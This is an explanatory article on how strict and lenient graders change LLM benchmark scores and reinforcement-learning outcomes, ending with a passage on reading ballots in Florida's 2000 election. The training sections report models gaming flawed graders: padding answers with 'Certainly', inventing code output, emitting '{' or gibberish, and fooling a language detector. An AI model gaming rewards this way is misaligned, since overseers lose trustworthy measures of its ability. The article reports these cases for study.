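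A model's intended answer can be clear even when it isn't one of the options. When asked for the probability that neither of two randomly chosen whole numbers from 1 to 10 is the square of the other, one model calculated 0.91 and reported that none of the options matched. The annotators classified this as an irrelevant response. By the definition, its intended answer is 0.91, which is wrong because the correct value is 0.95. The response scores zero either way, but an evaluator who counts it as unreadable will look for a fault in the grader when the mistake was in the model's arithmetic.

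## How much scores change when the reading rule changes

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader for MATH-Hard, the mathematics part of its Open LLM Leaderboard, and re-marked all 3,751 submitted models. MATH-Hard has 1,324 high-school and university problems, and each prompt contained five worked examples. The old grader looked for the required closing sentence, converted the text in the answer's position into a symbolic expression, and compared that with the reference answer. The new grader, Math-Verify, recognises many more ways of stating an answer and more kinds of mathematical object. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points.

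The old grader could fail at any step. One model concluded that "the perimeter of one of these triangles is 14 + 7√2 inches", and the grader extracted nothing because it wasn't the required sentence. Another gave (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞), the usual notation for all numbers below −14 or above −3, and the grader couldn't convert it. The grader also treated "k = 1" as different from 1.

Some models gained far more than the average. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the answer in a LaTeX box, and Qwen's more than doubled. By subject, scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets of solutions or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just behind them. On the overall leaderboard, which combines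 several tests, the first four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

These figures compare two graders, neither of which is perfect. The announcement includes no hand-marked sample, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that the looser grader accepts. Most of the gain is probably real, though. The rejected answers shown in the announcement are plainly correct, and Hugging Face first became suspicious because Qwen's models scored far below the results their developer reported.

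### Splitting the loss in two

Finding out how much of a loss comes from extraction and how much from the equivalence check requires deciding separately which responses are correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, did this for 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Six tasks are multiple-choice tests, four require answering a question by copying words from a passage, and five are sets of math problems with free-form answers.

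The models were instructed to end their responses with "Final answer:" and their answer. A pattern extracted the text after those words, and a task-specific check compared it with the reference: exact match for option letters, ROUGE-L (a measure of how much wording two texts share) for answers from a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematics. Separately, a model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super, read the question, the whole response and the reference, and judged whether the response was correct. Eleven people made 3,212 judgments on a sample of the same responses and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time.

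The pattern and Nemotron marked identical responses, so any gap between the two scores comes from the marking. It splits like this:

```
pattern score − reader score = −U + (A − R)

U = share of responses the pattern can't read and the reader marks correct
A = share the pattern reads and accepts, but the reader marks wrong
R = share the pattern reads and rejects, but the reader marks correct
```

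U is the extraction loss. An unreadable response gets no credit, so U can only lower the score, by at most the unreadable rate. The part in brackets comes from the equivalence check and can raise the score if wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections. The table gives the split for three of the models. The figures are averages over the tasks of one kind, in percentage points except in the last column, which gives the average change in rank among the 36 models.

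| Model | Tasks | Total change | Extraction | Equivalence check | Change of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Mathematics | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 | Up 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
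| Gemma-3 4B | Answers from a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | Down 1.5 |

Llama-3 70B, a large open model from Meta, lost its marks in mathematics almost entirely because the pattern could not extract its answers. Averaged over the five problem sets, the pattern could read nothing in more than 60% of its responses. That average weights two competition papers of 30 problems each the same as much larger sets. The unreadable rate was 6.7% on one set of simple word problems, 25.4% on GSM8K, 92.1% on MATH and 100% on both competition papers. On MATH the model lost 73.1 points, nearly all of them in extraction. On the 2025 competition paper it lost only 10 points, despite the 100% rate, because it had solved few of the problems.

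Qwen-3 32B has the opposite problem. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern nearly always found something after "Final answer:", but the exact match then rejected it. The pattern takes the rest of the line, so a model that writes the letter followed by the option's text would fail even with the right letter. Whether that is a failure of extraction or of equivalence is partly a matter of definition. The split counts a failure as extraction only when the pattern finds nothing, so a pattern that takes too much text, or the wrong text, produces a failure of equivalence. A developer could fix the problem with the option's text by changing either the pattern or the matching rule.

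The loss on multiple choice grew with model size, from 3.2 points for Qwen-3 4B to 7.0, 19.3 and 23.8 for the 8B, 14B and 32B versions. The 32B model lost 38.6 points and 26 places on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 5.8 points and one place on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

Rankings change more when some models lose many more points than others. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places on multiple choice although its score hardly changed, because the models around it lost points. On questions answered from a passage, it lost 30.8 points but fell only 1.5 places, since most of the other models also lost heavily. The pattern could extract practically all of its answers to the passage questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses to models that followed the format but wrote more than the reference phrase, which lowers the share of words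 the two have in common.

### When a model reads only the leftovers

Some evaluators, like Wang and colleagues, use a model-based reader only when the patterns can't extract an answer from a response. The split above suggests a limit to this design, since the model-based reader is never used on answers that a pattern extracted but the equivalence check rejected.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested it with their own small reader, an existing network of 210 million parameters that they trained on about a million of Nemotron's verdicts. They compared three graders: the pattern alone, the pattern with the small reader as backup, and the small reader alone. The figures are the percentage of responses on which each grader's verdict matched Nemotron's.

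| Tasks | Pattern alone | Pattern, then reader | Reader for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

The backup recovered about a fifth of the possible improvement on multiple choice, a seventh on questions answered from a passage, and two fifths in mathematics. The small reader was trained on Nemotron's verdicts, so the right-hand column slightly overstates its performance. This doesn't change the main finding that most of the pattern grader's errors came after it had extracted something. An evaluator who reports that the grader extracted an answer from 99% of responses has ruled out failed extraction but may have missed these more common errors.

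### Checking both graders against people

The comparison so far treats Nemotron's verdicts as correct. Its 97.5% agreement with people makes this reasonable for gaps of 10 or 20 points, but a difference as small as Gemma's 0.3 points is well within Nemotron's error. Nemotron and the people disagreed on 80 responses, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues judged a third of those ambiguous, with either verdict reasonable.

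*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, includes a smaller comparison. Its developers gave three models 100 questions from each of four tests and asked them to answer with "the answer is X". They then marked each of the 1,200 responses in three ways, using patterns from an earlier project, three model-based readers whose verdicts they averaged, and a person. Each cell below gives the percentage marked correct by the patterns, the models and the person, in that order.

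| Test | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen-3 32B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 79 / 84 / 85 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 61 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 82 / 93 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 49.3 / 50 | 54 / 64 / 62 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

The patterns never gave a higher score than the person did, and on GSM8K they missed more than a third of Llama's correct answers. They matched the person exactly on all three of Gemma's multiple-choice scores. The developers attribute the difference to minor formatting such as bold type, italics and boxes, which was mostly absent from Gemma's answers.

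On MMLU, Gemma scores one point higher than Qwen when the patterns are used for grading and five points lower when the person grades the same responses. With 100 questions, a five-point gap is only five questions, so the sample can't show which model is better at MMLU. It does show that the choice of grader can change which model ranks higher.

The model-based readers' scores were much closer to the person's, differing by at most two points. In two of the largest differences, for Gemma on MMLU-Pro and Qwen on GPQA, the readers were more lenient than the person. Only one person seems to have marked each response, so the comparison doesn't measure how often people would disagree. It also isn't fully independent of the larger study, because Gisserot-Boukhlef worked on both.

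Similar evidence comes from questions about a passage, which are traditionally scored by exact match or by F1, a measure of the words that two answers share. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) collected human marks on answers from eight models and compared them with automatic marks. The most lenient threshold in the study, which counted an answer as right at an F1 of only 0.3, gave a correlation of 0.451 with the human marks. The weakest result for a model-based reader was 0.653. Loosening the threshold didn't solve the problem, because F1 doesn't measure whether the extra or missing words matter.

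### Marking old responses and generating new ones

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and separated the effects of re-marking responses from those of generating new ones. They tested two closed models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general open models and four open models specialised in cybersecurity.

Among the re-marked results, the most extreme was for Primus-Merged, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark RedSage-Bench calculates three scores from the same responses, and none is specified as the official one. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference, while prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. Primus-Merged got 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. A model that gives the correct letter and then explains its choice fails exact match but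 passes prefix match. However, prefix match also passes a response that opens "A common mistake is" when the correct answer is A.

Primus-Merged is an outlier. The choice of extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models, and the median gap among those eight was 1.3 points. Primus-Merged also accounts for much of the disagreement over severity codes described earlier. The two rules disagreed on 96.5% of its responses, compared with 30.4% across all models.

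The equivalence check made a bigger difference on questions that ask which group carried out an attack. Security companies often give the same group different names. APT28 and Fancy Bear, for example, are one organisation. CTI-Bench, another benchmark, has a strict rule that accepts only the reference name and a lenient rule that also accepts aliases and related groups. A third rule, from AthenaBench, marks each answer simply as right or wrong. Scores on these questions differed between rules for all ten models, by a median of 33.5 points and by as much as 70. Part of this gap comes from strict marking rejecting aliases, which are correct answers. But a related group is a different group, so giving credit for it changes what counts as knowing the answer.

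Other large changes in the audit came from generating new responses. SecEval limits answers to five tokens. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so it returned an error message to every request. The grader searched these messages for option letters, found a few by accident, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. No reading rule could have recovered that score from the first run, because the model had written nothing. But a strict rule would have made the fault easier to spot by extracting no answer from any of the 2,189 error messages.

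The settings for randomness can matter as much. The paper behind the CyberMetric benchmark tells evaluators to sample each token with some randomness, but the published code always picks the most likely one. Primus-Merged's scores differed by 40 points between these two settings, and 274 of its 500 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Berriche and colleagues attribute the change mainly to how the model generated its answers and whether it kept to the format, rather than to its knowledge. Re-marking the stored responses would not show what the model does under the other setting, even though a drop like this can look like a problem with how the answers were read.

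### Letter probabilities against written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that letter probabilities often disagreed with written answers in the older chat models they tested, and the gap can still be large in newer ones. In the audit, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench from its written answers and 86.6% from its letter probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% from written answers and 59.2% from probabilities. The median difference among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

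Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the same comparison for their 36 models, using Nemotron to mark the written answers, and found that written answers scored much higher. When the models could reason before answering, their written answers averaged 62.0% on MMLU and 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 39.9% and 21.1% from probabilities. Reasoning explains only part of the gap, because the MMLU average was still 59.4% when the prompt told the models to write only the final answer.

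These results don't support a general rule for converting one method's scores to the other's. Gemma-4's written score on RedSage-Bench depended on matching a pattern, so it may be low partly because the pattern missed some answers. The written scores in the 36-model study don't have that problem, because its reader could follow free-form text. An evaluator who sees a large gap between the two methods needs to look at the responses before deciding which score is wrong.

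### How far the rankings moved

To measure the settings' combined effect, Berriche and colleagues reran the ten models through a single system that fixed nine settings wherever the benchmark allowed, including the prompt, the length limit, the randomness and the rule for unreadable answers. A model-based reader did both the extraction and the equivalence check. Another model used as the reader gave the same verdict on 99.6% of responses.

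Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose five places on the computer-security part of MMLU and fell five on SecEval. All four specialised models fell three to seven places on the MMLU part, which matters to anyone who chose one of them for its rank on that test.

Spearman's correlation, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. It was −0.47 on the MMLU part, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six. The MMLU part has only 100 questions, so chance in the choice of questions could have affected the result. The researchers randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They did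 not run the models repeatedly, so this check does not cover variation between runs.

These rank changes combine the effects of new prompts, new limits and new marking, so they don't isolate the effect of the reading rule. The re-marking results are better evidence of that effect, and they suggest a small change for most models and a very large one for a few.

### Rewriting answers without changing them

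Both mathematics studies above relied on Math-Verify, so its error rate matters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show a response by Falcon-3 7B, a small open model, to a geometry problem whose answer is 45. The response ended with "Final answer:" and 45 in a LaTeX box. The extraction pattern found the boxed 45, but the equivalence check failed to match it with the correct answer.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured such errors without human marking. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or a line break, and gave them to a grader as if a model had written them. Any rejection must then be wrong. The reverse test changes the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance must be wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four open-source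 graders.

| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Share of answers that got a verdict | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-step cascade: same text, close number, same algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
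| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Hugging Face had earlier reported that a standard evaluation library accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed difficulties with LaTeX. Xin's results point to a much simpler cause for three of the four graders, which accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The same fault made the flexible GSM8K rule reject "18." earlier, and a programmer can fix it in a line or two.

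By contrast, the cascade gave no wrong verdicts on equivalent answers, but on 12.7% of them it crashed or failed to parse the text and gave no verdict. If an evaluator counts these as wrong answers, the model loses the marks just as it would from a wrong verdict. Crashes are easy to log, unlike wrong verdicts, so the distinction still helps the person repairing the grader.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so evaluators who use Math-Verify need to report which setting they chose. Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, which is fair to the graders but means that the four percentages aren't based on exactly the same answers. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because real benchmarks contain few sets and intervals. On the real answers alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade was slightly ahead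 of the DeepSeek-Math rules.

The test can show that a grader has a particular fault and which answers trigger it, but it doesn't estimate how many marks a real model loses. A model may seldom write those answers, and the extraction step may strip a trailing full stop before the comparison. Xin makes the same reservation.

The reverse test found one fault of that kind. The cascade accepts a number if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000:

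```
accept if |answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|
```

An answer that is off by exactly 1 meets the condition whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references at or above it. The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's overall acceptance rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. Answering 10,001 instead of 10,000 is usually fine for a measured length but wrong for the number of people who bought a ticket. A tighter tolerance only raises the threshold. The limit of one part in a million in the 7/9 example would accept off-by-one answers once the reference reached a million, so whole-number answers need an exact comparison.

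### Where the rule hardly matters

GPT-5.4's rank changed by at most one place on any benchmark in the audit, while each of the other nine models moved by more than two places on at least one benchmark. These figures measure changes in rank, not in score. The comparison presumably left out GPT-5.4's failed run on SecEval, because a score of 0.3% would have put it at or near the bottom, and the table shows no change in its rank on that benchmark.

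Answers from open models can be equally easy to extract. The pattern grader changed the multiple-choice scores of the four Gemma-3 models by at most 0.3 points. *ABCD* tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using a prompt that asked for the full text of an option instead of its letter. When its patterns failed, the grader took the final sentence of the response, but this rarely happened. Molfese and colleagues also found that simple patterns agreed closely with people when the prompt fixed the format or gave examples.

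Examples in the prompt may be part of the reason. *ABCD* put five worked examples before its questions, whereas the 36-model study gave none. But the old Open LLM Leaderboard also gave five, and many models did not copy the sentence the examples used. That sentence, which included "I hope it is correct", was unusual, and models that had learned to put their answers in a box tended to keep doing so. Asking for a format close to what a model already uses probably works better than demonstrating an unusual one.

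Reliable formatting prevents only the losses that come from failed extraction. On an easy set of school science questions, the pattern extracted an answer from every response by SmolLM-2 1.7B, a small open model, but the model still lost 79.2 points because the equivalence check rejected extracted answers. A quick way to catch such cases is to read a few dozen answers that the grader extracted and then marked wrong, starting with the models whose scores look too low.

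## What strict and lenient graders do when they train models

The main way to train a model with a grader is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a question, the grader marks each one, and the training algorithm makes the answers with good marks more likely and the rest less likely. After thousands of questions, the model has adapted to the grader, including the grader's mistakes.

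A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same question:

```
advantage = (answer's mark − group's average mark) / standard deviation of the group's marks
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers, two are correct, and the grader can parse only one of the correct ones. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages the other correct answer as much as the six wrong ones. If the grader can parse neither correct answer, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

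### Right answers that the grader rejects

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected answers to maths problems that a common rule-based grader, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong even though each was in the required box. Two language models re-marked the answers and agreed that 87,000 of the 226,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

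Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured what share of correct answers graders accept. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based graders accepted 86% of the correct ones on average, and over 99% of the answers they accepted were right. The graders rejected fewer correct answers from weaker models, probably because those models solved fewer of the problems whose answers are hard to parse. On a set of general science questions, one of the graders accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

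The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% is a share of the right answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right, a grader that misses 14% of the right ones rejects 112 right answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

Both groups had a small language model regrade the answers that the rules rejected. Xu and colleagues' version raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, with about 6% more training time. Almost all of the gain came from one benchmark, a set of 250 problems they chose because the answers are hard to grade. The average over the other three rose by only 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points over six benchmarks, with 26% more training time. In these experiments, wrong rejections lowered scores by a few points, mostly on questions whose answers the rules parse badly.

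### When errors are random

If a grader's errors are random, one number summarises how much they weaken training. Let a be the wrong acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers marked right) and b the wrong rejection rate (the share of right answers marked wrong). A right answer then earns an average mark of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

```
J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b
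```

If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 14% of right ones (b), right answers earn 0.86 on average and wrong ones earn 0.02. The difference, J, is 0.84. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that training time grows roughly in proportion to 1/J, so training with this grader takes about 19% more steps than with a perfect one. A J of 0.5 doubles the time. When J is zero, the marks don't favour right answers over wrong ones, and when it is negative, they push the model towards wrong answers.

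Swapping the two rates also gives 0.84, so J doesn't distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one. GRPO does, because it divides by the standard deviation of the marks. The table shows each grader's training signal as a percentage of a perfect grader's, using Rad and colleagues' formula, which divides J by that standard deviation.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Strict: accepts 2% of wrong, rejects 14% of right | Lenient: accepts 14% of wrong, rejects 2% of right |
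|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 60% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 60% | 83% |

Accepting wrong answers does more harm on questions the model usually gets wrong, and rejecting right answers does more harm on questions it usually gets right. The formula averages over an unlimited number of answers, but real groups are small, so the percentages are only a guide.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping marks at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate marks. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when all the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when all were wrong acceptances. At J = 0 it barely improved, and at J = −0.1 its accuracy fell to 0.16%. They link the difference at 0.3 to their result on late training, but that result favours graders without wrong rejections, which did worse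 here. The table's first row explains the difference better, since this model was wrong most of the time throughout training. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

### When the model can learn the error

Most grader errors are systematic. A rule that can't parse boxed answers fails on every one, and the model controls whether it writes a box. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect grader. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to add and subtract decimals, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, with four answers per question.

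One planted error rejected right answers containing `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The researchers chose this code because models trained with accurate marks often wrote it. Another error rejected right answers without it. Other errors accepted wrong answers close to the reference, or any response containing a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly after training, according to an accurate grader.

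| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that contain `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2 | 54.3 |
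| Accepts answers within 100% of the reference | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rejecting the common format only delayed learning. Once the models stopped writing `\[`, the grader marked their answers accurately and they nearly caught up with the models trained without grading errors. But OLMo lost about nine points when the rule required `\[`, so a delay can still leave a model behind when training ends on schedule.

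An extreme version of strict grading rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic under this grading, but it also taught them unwanted habits.

Wrong acceptances either stalled learning or made accuracy collapse. When the grader tolerated near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. Nearly all marks were then the same and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and learning also stalled. With "python", they started writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy collapsed.

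To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the accurate grader to calculate how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger were. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Common triggers that tended to appear in worse answers caused collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial answers, and rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it was in only 5.9% of them initially. The model stopped using it and ended with 89% accuracy. Triggers that tended to appear in better answers mostly produced plateaus.

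A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training turns out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the reference answer halved the tolerance and lowered the initial rate of wrong acceptance, but the results were worse because the models learned to over- or underestimate. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, tolerances caused collapse until the researchers cut them to one part in 10,000, and even then learning stalled. The three-step grader in Xin's audit uses the same tolerance.

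A model that learns to avoid wrong rejections shifts towards giving right answers in a form the grader accepts, so the error becomes rarer and J rises towards 1. A model that learns to exploit wrong acceptances makes that error more common, and once the grader accepts nearly everything, a is close to 1 and J is close to 0. Strict marking is therefore usually the safer mistake in training.

A strict grader is safer only if it accepts some correct answers that the model can switch to. If it rejects every correct answer to a group of questions, perhaps because it can't parse any form of the reference, the model has no such option. Egashira and colleagues note that training on such questions can at best reach a plateau.

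The experiment used planted errors and simple sums, so it shows what can happen rather than how often it does. The pattern held over three repeated runs and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Using the accurate grader on every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

### Model-based graders under pressure

Huang and colleagues saw models exploit a grader without anyone planting an error. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge answers, and it did better than its untrained version on a fixed set of examples. They then used it during training to re-mark answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. After about 450 training steps, its marks rose sharply, but marks from GPT-4o, which they used as an independent check, showed no such improvement. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single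 symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the language-model grader accepted. The trained model's best average score on the benchmarks was 55.6%, against 55.0% with the rules alone, and its accuracy later fell sharply.

A fixed test set contains few answers like "{", so the grader's accuracy on it revealed little about this weakness. The model being trained did not exploit the untrained version of the grader, which had produced the 2.3-point gain, but that version also accepted about 24% of such symbols when Huang and colleagues tried them deliberately. They suspect the model was too weak to find the flaw.

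They had better results with xVerify, a model that returns a verdict without first writing any reasoning. It accepted at most about 1% of their main types of trick answer, and its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But a judge that gives plain verdicts can still be exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge with binary verdicts that was used in ten training runs on maths. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another study, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted.

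Some readers supply an answer themselves when the response doesn't contain one. Accepting an empty response is an extreme form of this fault, because an empty response has no intended answer. The fault adds some undeserved marks to a benchmark score, but in training it can teach the model to stop answering.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on about 4,000 science and maths questions with expert marks. Models trained specifically for marking were the most accurate but missed valid variants of an answer, while general models recognised more variants but risked accepting more wrong answers.

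The strongest evidence that lenient grading doesn't always ruin training comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. Zhang graded one copy with the original tests, about three per task, which let many faulty programs through, and the other with about a hundred newer tests per task. The original tests inflated scores by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two copies finished only 0.20 points apart. Wrong acceptances did not become more common, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

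Some of this apparent leniency came from faults in the newer tests. When Zhang audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the newer ones, only about 48% were actually wrong. The original tests still rewarded many faulty programs. These rewards did little harm, probably because each loose test accepts wrong programs specific to its own task. The model therefore had no single trick to learn, whereas an empty response or an opening phrase can work on every question. Zhang's models were small, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

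### Better formatting or better reasoning

A grader that marks correct answers wrong because of their format can make training look more effective than it was. The untrained model loses marks for its format. Training with the same grader teaches it the format, so its score rises even if it is no better at the task.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which had reported improvements with random rewards or no external rewards. Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. The researchers suggested that better prompts, answer parsing and generation settings could produce much of the reported improvement without training.

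*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper reported gains of 28.8 points when training rewarded correct answers, 21.4 when it gave rewards at random, and 16.4 when it rewarded only the format. It put the untrained model's accuracy at about 49%, but another evaluation had found 64.3%, and two more found 63.6% and 64.8%.

Against the 64.3% baseline, the gain shrinks to about 13.5 points from rewarding correct answers, about 6 from random rewards, and about 1 from rewarding the format. So roughly half of the headline gain could come from the evaluation underrating the untrained model. Learning the format could account for much of that half, but sampling settings and length limits may also have contributed.

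A commenter on the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, which would leave the gain unchanged. The analysts replied that they couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their explanation is plausible, because the trained model would have less to gain from a better evaluation if training had already taught it the format. "Half" is best read as a rough upper estimate for this one case.

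*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports part of the explanation. In its experiments, the official chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's question, sharply reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, so the measured baseline is probably too low in training runs that start with the template. Random rewards did little for the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had already learned to follow instructions, as the format account predicts. But they also had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or made it worse.

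Memorization, like format, could explain the gains from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before, and training may have helped it recall them. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question.

Small differences between graders can also shift the baseline. *Same Answer, New Box* describes an extra step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. When the reference is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer isn't, the code looks for a letter in the text. An untrained model that ignores the requested format can still score points this way, but it would get none from a grader without that step.

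Developers can separate gains in formatting from gains in correctness by saving the model's responses from before and after training and grading both sets for intent. Suppose the share of answers the grader can't read falls from 30% to 2%, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not its answer is readable. Under strict grading, its score rises from 49% to 68.6%. Grading for intent gives 70% both times, so the whole 19.6-point gain comes from formatting.

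## How Florida read unclear ballots in 2000

Election officials, like graders of language models, have to choose between strict marking and reading for intent. The best-documented case is the US presidential election of November 2000, whose outcome depended on Florida. Republican George W. Bush led Democrat Al Gore by 1,784 votes on the state's first count, and by 537 out of about 6 million ballots when Florida certified its result on 26 November. Counting machines had recorded no valid vote for president on about 175,000 ballots, equivalent to a grader being unable to read 2.9% of a model's answers. There were more than 300 times as many of these ballots as votes in Bush's final lead, so the way officials read them could decide the presidency.

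### Punch cards and chads

About 60% of Florida's voters used Votomatic punch cards. The voter slid a card into a frame that showed the candidates' names, then pushed a stylus through a small pre-cut rectangle next to one of them. The scrap of card that should fall out is called a *chad*. A machine later recorded a vote wherever it detected a hole.

A voter who pushed too weakly could leave the chad attached and covering the hole. This produced an *undervote*, a ballot on which the machine reads no choice for an office. Voters who skipped the race on purpose also produced undervotes, and the machine recorded both the same way. An *overvote* is a ballot on which the machine reads more than one choice for an office. Some voters punched two holes because the ballot's layout confused them. Others, on paper ballots for optical scanners, filled in a candidate's oval and then wrote the same candidate's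 name in the write-in space.

A Palm Beach County spokesman gave CBS News a list of the ways a chad could fail to detach. Under a guideline the county adopted in 1990, some of these counted as votes.

| Name | State of the chad | Vote under the 1990 guideline? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging door | One corner loose | Yes |
| Swinging door | Two corners loose | Yes |
| Tri | Three corners loose | Yes |
| Pregnant | Bulging, with no corner loose | No |
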